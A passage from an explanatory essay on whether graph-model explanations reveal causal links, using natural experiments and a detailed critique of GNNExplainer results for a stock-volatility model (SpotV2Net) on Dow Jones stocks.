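Exposure is how far the shock moves the mediator at a given date. Propagation is how strongly that movement carries over to the outcome by the final date, with the other variables held fixed. In one example, a shock to X raises M by 0.4, and each unit of M raises Y by 0.2 a period later, so M contributes +0.08. X also has a delayed direct effect of −0.08 on Y. The two effects cancel, so Y's total response is zero even though M transmits part of the shock.

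This method needs no ordering of the mediators and allows feedback between them. The analyst instead chooses how far forward to trace the mediators' movements. The choice matters because any effect an early movement has already had on other variables is attributed to those variables at later dates. In an application to news about oil supply, movements in consumer prices during the first six months accounted for much of the later fall in US industrial production. The Federal Reserve's interest rate contributed little because the news hardly moved it.

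A high attribution for B shows that B's movements help to predict A, which is at most evidence about propagation. It is not evidence about exposure, which is whether a shock at C would move B.

Neither method solves the problem of a missing common shock, because both assume that the model's innovations combine exactly as many shocks as there are variables. This assumption fails for the two banks, which have three shocks and two variables. A VAR would estimate that a unit of $e$ raises B by 1 and then A by 0.5, when the true effect on A is zero. Relating A directly to measurements of $e$ from outside the model would give the right answer.

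### Evidence from outside the model

Suppose that a graph model highlights a link from B to A with a delay of one day. The test is to find a shock $s$ that hit B for reasons unrelated to A, and to estimate the response of A after $h$ days:

$$A_{t+h} = a_h + r_h\,s_t + \text{error}$$

To get the model's prediction of $r_1$, the analyst can feed it the same change in B and record the forecast. For the two banks, the prediction is 0.5 per unit and the true value is 0. If the shock can reach A only through B, dividing A's response by B's gives the effect of B on A. For example, a shock that raises B by 2 and A by 0.6 implies an effect of 0.3 per unit.

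| Evidence | Example | What could go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| An outside shock to one node | A computer failure at one bank | Investors may start to doubt other banks' systems too |
| A natural experiment | A storm that cuts power in one region | The storm may also change demand next door |
| A policy change | A new toll on one road | The authorities may have acted because traffic was already changing |
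| A controlled intervention | Slip-road signals switched on at random times | The changes may be too small to resemble a serious disruption |

The analyst should write down the expected direction, delay and size of the response before looking at the outcome, then check whether nodes the model treats as unconnected also respond. If they do, the event was probably a common shock.

A single event is rarely enough to detect an effect. With the variances of the first example, A's average response to $n$ separate shocks has a standard error of $\sqrt{2/n}$. Distinguishing an effect of 0.5 from zero at two standard errors therefore takes about 32 one-unit shocks, or a single shock of nearly six units. Road accidents are common enough for this, but bank failures are rarer and tend to occur together.

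*Natural Disasters and the Nonprofit Sector* (Cortez-Rodriguez, 2026) shows how a natural experiment can overturn an association. Earlier studies found that the revenue and assets of US charities rose slightly after disasters, perhaps because of donations. Cortez-Rodriguez used data on more than 3,000 counties from 1991 to 2021 and matched each newly exposed county to unexposed ones with similar histories. The definition of exposure accounted for damage in neighbouring counties. The study found no evidence of an effect on revenue.

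The method requires a network known in advance. A graph model trained on earlier data could supply a candidate. However, the study combines damage to a county and damage to its neighbours into one yes-or-no measure of exposure, so the result does not isolate the spillover between counties. The study also assumes that the matched counties would have followed the same trend without the disaster.

Another option is to switch off a link. *Telling coordination from coincidence* (Couture, 2026), a draft by an independent researcher, measures how much forecasts of a group's movement improve when they account for interaction between members. The measure was 0.023 for pairs of zebrafish and 0.089 for groups of three. In darkness, where the fish could not see each other, both fell to zero. Darkness might also change how each fish swims, so the experiment included fish recorded alone in the same conditions.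 In another experiment, a real fish swam with a virtual partner, and the measure fell from 0.063 to 0.019 when the partner stopped responding to it.

Couture also proves that no linear measure of this kind can distinguish interaction from an unrecorded common input that produces the same statistical patterns, so the interventions provide information that the recordings alone do not. In a forecasting network, the closest equivalents to these interventions are the loss of a power line between two regions or the closure of a road between two junctions. If the forecast for one side still depends on the other after the link is gone, and the forecast is accurate, the link probably did not cause the original dependence.

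### What explanations offer without causal proof

An explanation can narrow down what to test. Wade's 465 stocks form 215,760 ordered pairs. If none had a real link, testing every pair at the 5% level would produce about 10,800 false positives, while testing a shortlist of 20 links from a faithful explanation on later data would produce about one. This is a good use of a forecasting model even if most of the shortlist reflects common shocks, because each failed test takes little effort and may point to a variable the model lacks.

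A faithful explanation can also indicate when a forecast is likely to fail. If a sensor's data feed breaks, the forecasts that rely most on that sensor become less trustworthy, whether or not traffic there affects traffic at the forecast locations. Kechyn found that forecasts relied strongly on promotion data for only about 20% of a sample of regularly promoted products. A retailer with wrong promotion records could check those forecasts first.

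The same reasoning applies when the source node is only a proxy for a common shock. Suppose that B enters a turbulent period of its own, and the variance of $e$ rises from 1 to 9. The best weight on B falls from 0.5 to 0.1, but the trained model still uses 0.5. Its squared error rises from 1.5 to

$$0.25 \times 1 + 0.25 \times 9 + 1 = 3.5$$

which is worse than the 2.0 from ignoring B altogether. An analyst who knows that A's forecast depends on B, and sees trouble that is specific to B, has reason to override the forecast before the errors appear.

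## A published case: volatility spillovers among 30 US stocks

Brini and Toscano apply GNNExplainer to SpotV2Net, their model of stock volatility, partly to understand "volatility transmission channels". GNNExplainer identifies Amgen, Salesforce and Honeywell as the three most influential sources for every stock in the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of 30 large US companies. SpotV2Net forecasts better than several alternatives, so the explanations are worth examining closely.

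### The data and the model

The data run from 1 June 2020 to 10 May 2023 and cover the 30 companies that were in the index when Brini and Toscano wrote the paper. They used one-second prices to estimate each stock's volatility at 14 points in every trading day, about 30 minutes apart, which gives 10,318 points over 737 days. They trained the model on the first 73% of these, tuned its settings on the next 8%, and tested it on the last 19%, which starts in mid-October 2022.

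Each stock is a node in a graph that connects every stock to every other. A node's features are the stock's own volatility and its co-volatility with each of the other 29 stocks, which measures how strongly two prices move together at a given moment. Each of these 30 series includes the current value and the 42 before it, which cover three trading days, so a node has 30 × 43 = 1,290 features. For each pair of stocks, the edge features are the volatility of each stock's volatility and the co-volatility of the two volatilities, also with 42 lags. Two attention layers set the weights of the connections.

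An example from March 2023 motivates the edge features. After Silicon Valley Bank and Signature Bank failed, volatility rose for American Express, Visa and Caterpillar, but the co-volatility of volatilities rose sharply only between American Express and Visa, the two financial companies. Brini and Toscano suggest that such peaks may indicate stronger spillovers, although news that affected all financial companies could also produce them.

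### What the accuracy results support

The table shows errors for forecasts 30 minutes ahead in the test period.

| Model | Squared error (× 10⁻⁸) | QLIKE |
|---|---|---|
| Linear model | 5.089 | 0.343 |
| Boosted decision trees | 6.232 | 0.429 |
| Recurrent network | 5.198 | 0.359 |
| SpotV2Net without edge features | 5.115 | 0.354 |
| SpotV2Net | 4.273 | 0.286 |

SpotV2Net's squared error is 16% lower than the linear model's, and its lead over every alternative is statistically significant. It also does best at forecasting the whole next trading day at once, with a squared error of 4.342 compared with 5.312 for the version without edge features. The edge features therefore improve this model, although the tables give only one error per model and don't show how much it varies across training seeds.

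Without the edge features, the graph model's squared error is statistically indistinguishable from the linear model's, and its QLIKE is significantly worse. The linear model gives every other stock the same coefficient, so it can use only their combined volatility. The graph model can weight the other stocks separately, but this helped only once it had the edge features.

These comparisons don't show whether other stocks' data improve the forecasts at all, because no model uses only each stock's own past. The linear model, the decision trees and the recurrent network all use the other stocks' volatilities, and the version without edge features still connects every pair. Testing against a random graph would not help, because the graph is complete and any graph with the same number of edges would be identical. The closest equivalent would be to shuffle the edge features between pairs of stocks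 and retrain.

The gain from edge features may also have a mundane cause. In simplified form, the attention score for source $j$ and target $i$ is

$$e_{ij} = \mathrm{LeakyReLU}(s_i + t_j + c_{ij})$$

where $s_i$ depends only on the target's data, $t_j$ only on the source's, and $c_{ij}$ on the co-volatility of their volatilities. When all the scores are positive, $s_i$ cancels out in the softmax. Without $c_{ij}$, the weights are then the same for every target. The layer has no separate term for a node's own data, so every stock also ends up with the same new state. The version without edge features can tell targets apart in these layers only because LeakyReLU treats negative scores differently.

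Edge features may therefore help partly by letting the model distinguish one target from another, and that part of the improvement would not be evidence of spillovers. Adding a separate own-data term to both versions would test this. If the two versions then performed equally well, the edge features would have been making up for a weakness in the design.

### From a mask to five stocks

Brini and Toscano ran GNNExplainer for all 30 targets at every time step in the validation and test periods, producing about 84,000 explanations. They kept the five most influential nodes in each explanation. Two heatmaps, one per period, show how often each source appeared in the explanations for each target.

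The paper describes the objective as minimising the entropy of the forecast, which has the problem with numerical outputs described earlier. PyTorch Geometric, the software it links to, can avoid this problem by comparing the masked forecast with the model's original forecast.

The paper does not explain how the masks became lists of five stocks. According to PyTorch Geometric's *Source code for torch_geometric.explain.explanation*, the library forms a subgraph by dropping the nodes and edges whose mask value is zero. On a complete graph, few values are likely to be exactly zero, so nearly all 30 stocks would remain, and a further rule would be needed to reduce them to five.

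The ranking rule could change the result. Amgen has edges to 29 other stocks, and only one of them leads directly to a given target. One rule would rank the sources by that direct edge, while another would add up all 29 mask values, although the other 28 edges can affect the target only through the second layer. Adding them up seems more likely to give every target the same leading sources, because most of the edges counted do not end at the target. Brini and Toscano have released their code, so other researchers can check which rule they used.

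The units could also affect the ranking, as in the earlier example of volatilities in decimals. With 870 edges, the default size penalty in PyTorch Geometric starts at about 2.2, some 50 million times the model's typical squared error of around $4 \times 10^{-8}$. If the explainer had run on unscaled forecasts with the default settings, the forecasts would have had almost no effect on the masks, and the random starting values would have decided the ranking.

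The reported frequencies make this unlikely. New random values for each run would have given every stock about the same frequency. If one set had been reused, the explainer would have selected the same five stocks for a given target almost every time. Amgen's frequencies lie between these extremes, so the explainer's selections probably depended on something in the model or the data.

### Which frequencies are above chance

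If the explainer picked five of the 30 stocks at random, each would appear in 5/30 = 16.7% of explanations. If the target is always one of the five, the other four come from the remaining 29 stocks, and each of those would appear in 4/29 = 13.8% of explanations by chance. The table compares both chance levels with the approximate ranges that Brini and Toscano report across targets.

| Source | Reported frequency | Relative to 16.7% | Relative to 13.8% |
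|---|---|---|---|
| Amgen | 40–80% | 2.4–4.8 times | 2.9–5.8 times |
| Salesforce | 40–50% | 2.4–3.0 times | 2.9–3.6 times |
| Honeywell | 10–30% | 0.6–1.8 times | 0.7–2.2 times |
| Verizon and Walgreens | 10–30% | 0.6–1.8 times | 0.7–2.2 times |

How far a frequency can stray from chance depends on the number of independent explanations. The test period has 1,960 time steps, but the inputs at one step share 42 of their 43 dates with the inputs at the next. Only about 46 windows of that length fit into the period without overlapping. With 46 independent draws, the standard error around 16.7% is

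$$\sqrt{\frac{0.167 \times 0.833}{46}} \approx 0.055$$

so anything from about 6% to 28% is within two standard errors of chance. This is a rough calculation, and probably a cautious one, because the explainer's random starts make successive explanations less alike than their inputs.

Amgen and Salesforce are well above this range, while Honeywell, Verizon and Walgreens are mostly inside it. Honeywell may be slightly more influential than the average stock, but its reported range is the same as Verizon's and Walgreens's, so ranking it as the third most influential source means little.

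The same leaders appear in the validation and test periods, so the trained model behaves consistently over time. But both heatmaps explain the same trained model, so they don't show that a newly trained one would have the same leaders. An earlier version of the paper gives some evidence that it would. Brini and Toscano found the same three leaders there using a less accurate version of SpotV2Net, with a test error of 4.885 instead of 4.273. However, both versions of the paper use the same data, so a problem in the data could have affected both results.

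In that earlier version, Goldman Sachs often appeared in no more than 10% of explanations, even though the test period includes the bank failures of March 2023. One would expect a map of how shocks spread to give a large bank more weight in that month. A frequency calculated over all seven months could hide a few days of strong influence, so separate heatmaps for March would be more informative.

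### Why one list of sources might fit every target

If the explanations traced channels between particular companies, the leading sources should differ between targets. For example, American Express should matter more for Visa than for Caterpillar. Finding the same leading sources for all 30 stocks could mean that trouble at Amgen spreads across the whole market, but the model's design also favours this result.

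In the attention formula above, only $c_{ij}$ is specific to a pair of stocks. If it is small compared with $t_j$, the formula ranks sources in the same order for every target, as the original graph attention formula does. The edge features only partly correct this, because two of the three kinds describe a single stock and so become part of $s_i$ or $t_j$.

Amgen's selection is also hard to interpret because only 43 of the 1,290 features at its node are its own volatility. The other 1,247 are its co-volatilities with the rest of the index, so the node contains information about every other stock. The model might rely on the node mainly for this information about the market. Brini and Toscano state that they looked for influential subgraphs, not influential features, so the heatmaps cannot show whether it does. Scoring Amgen's own volatility separately from its co-volatilities would show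 this.

The overlap runs in the other direction too. If $V_i$ and $V_j$ are the squared volatilities of two stocks and $\rho$ is the correlation between their returns, their co-volatility is

$$C_{ij} = \rho\sqrt{V_i V_j}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad V_j = \frac{C_{ij}^2}{\rho^2 V_i}$$

Suppose that a target stock's volatility is $V_i = 1$, its co-volatility with Amgen is $C_{ij} = 1$, and their correlation is $\rho = 0.5$. Then Amgen's volatility $V_j$ must be 4. The target's own volatility and its co-volatility with Amgen are therefore enough to estimate Amgen's volatility whenever the correlation is fairly steady. As a result, deleting Amgen's node would remove only part of Amgen's data.

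The price data could also play a role. Brini and Toscano kept only trades executed on the New York Stock Exchange, but Amgen's main listing is on Nasdaq. Its price record may therefore be thinner than those of most other stocks in the sample, which would make its volatility estimates noisier and could give the model unusual inputs. This cannot be the full explanation, because Apple and Microsoft are also Nasdaq stocks and had only a moderate influence in the earlier version, while Salesforce trades mainly on the New York Stock Exchange. Repeating the estimates with trades from all exchanges would show whether the restriction to one exchange matters.

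### The business explanation

Brini and Toscano point out that Amgen, Salesforce and Honeywell all joined the index at the end of August 2020, near the start of the data. They add that during the pandemic Amgen was researching a Covid-19 vaccine, Salesforce gained from remote work, and Honeywell converted factories to make protective equipment. They write that the results "may suggest the presence of a drag effect" from companies in key sectors, which is suitably cautious. In the paper's conclusion, they write less cautiously that they "discovered the significant impact of the most recent additions to the DJIA index".

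The link with index membership is a surprising coincidence. Only Amgen and Salesforce are clearly above chance, and both are among the index's three newest members. The probability that two stocks drawn at random would both come from those three is 3/435, or 1 in 145. But Brini and Toscano noticed the pattern after seeing the result, and could have noticed many others, such as a shared sector, size or exchange. The model also has no input for index membership, and its data include all three companies from June 2020, before they joined. If joining the index were the cause, Amgen and Salesforce's lead should weaken in a model trained only on later data, for example from 2021 onwards.

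The pandemic explanations are weaker. The paper cites no source for Amgen's vaccine research, which remains unconfirmed. Even if all three explanations are correct, they fit other companies in the index at least as well. Johnson & Johnson brought a Covid-19 vaccine to market, Microsoft runs one of the largest cloud businesses, and 3M is a major maker of respirators, yet none of them is among the five leading sources in the journal version. Honeywell stayed in the top three between versions, but the reason given changed from higher demand for mass-produced goods to the production of protective equipment, so its ranking does not really test either explanation.

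Another problem is that the events belong to the training period, while the heatmaps cover forecasts from July 2022 to May 2023. The model may have learned to rely on Amgen in 2020 and 2021 and kept the same weights afterwards. If so, the heatmaps would reflect what the model learned in training and would not show that volatility was still spreading from Amgen in 2023.

Brini and Toscano's approach still has strengths. They explained every forecast in two periods instead of picking a few examples, and the complete graph did not rule out any pair in advance. GNNExplainer also evaluates all of a node's data together, which suits a model with more than a thousand features per node. There is good reason to think this model treats Amgen's node differently from the others, but it is not yet clear why.

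### Runs that would separate the readings

Amgen's lead has at least three possible explanations. A shock to Amgen may really raise volatility in other stocks. The trained model may rely on Amgen's node even though other data would work as well. Or the lead may be an artefact of the explainer, the selection rule or the data processing. The table lists what each explanation predicts.

| Run | Real channel | Model habit | Artefact |
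|---|---|---|---|
| Explain the same model with new random starts and other selection rules | Amgen still leads | Amgen still leads | The lead may shrink towards chance |
| Explain a copy of the model with random weights | The lead disappears | The lead disappears | Amgen may still lead |
| Retrain from ten seeds, with the stocks in a new order each time | Amgen leads in most runs | The leaders change | The leaders may follow the order |
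| Remove Amgen's data from all nodes and edges, then retrain | Other stocks' errors rise | Errors hardly change | Errors hardly change |
| Add a measure of market-wide volatility, then retrain | Amgen still leads | The lead shrinks if Amgen stood in for the market | Little change |
| Follow events that affect only Amgen | Other stocks' volatility rises | Only the forecasts rise | Neither rises |

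The first two runs need no retraining and would rule out many artefacts. The third includes reordering the stocks because each node lists its co-volatilities in the order of the other stocks, so a learned weight applies to a position in that list rather than to a particular company. In the fourth, a rise in errors is more informative than no rise, because the other stocks' recent volatility may already reflect a shock to Amgen.

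The bank failures of March 2023 provide another test using only the existing explanations. The co-volatility of volatilities between American Express and Visa peaked around 16 and 17 March, inside the test period. If the explainer can detect links between particular stocks, American Express should appear in Visa's explanations more often on those days than it did in the weeks before, and more often than it appears in Caterpillar's. If it does not, the heatmaps have missed the kind of link that the edge features are meant to capture.

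No one seems to have published a replication of the heatmaps, but Wade's study of 465 stocks suggests that the run with market-wide volatility is worth doing. In weekly forecasts for 2024 and 2025, a linear model fitted to each stock's own history had a squared error of 0.0329. The model with a correlation graph did only slightly better, at 0.0322, and those with graphs based on sectors and Granger tests did worse, at 0.0336 and 0.0337. When Wade added market-wide measures, such as credit spreads and the VIX index of expected volatility, the error fell for all three types of graph, to as little as 0.0298. The linear model did not receive these measures, so the comparison does not show how much of that gain depends on having a graph. It does show that a volatility model can lack market-wide information even when its graph connects many stocks, so one stock's node could act as a substitute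 for that information.

Only the last run in the table tests for a causal spillover, and it is the hardest to carry out. Amgen publishes results four times a year, so the dataset contains about 12 such announcements, and many other companies report in the same weeks. Amgen's drug trial results would make its effect easier to isolate, provided they have no bearing on the other health companies in the index. For each event, the analyst would record the model's forecasts for the other 29 stocks and compare them with the actual volatility 30 minutes later. If the forecasts rose but the volatility did not, Amgen's lead would be an artifact of the model.
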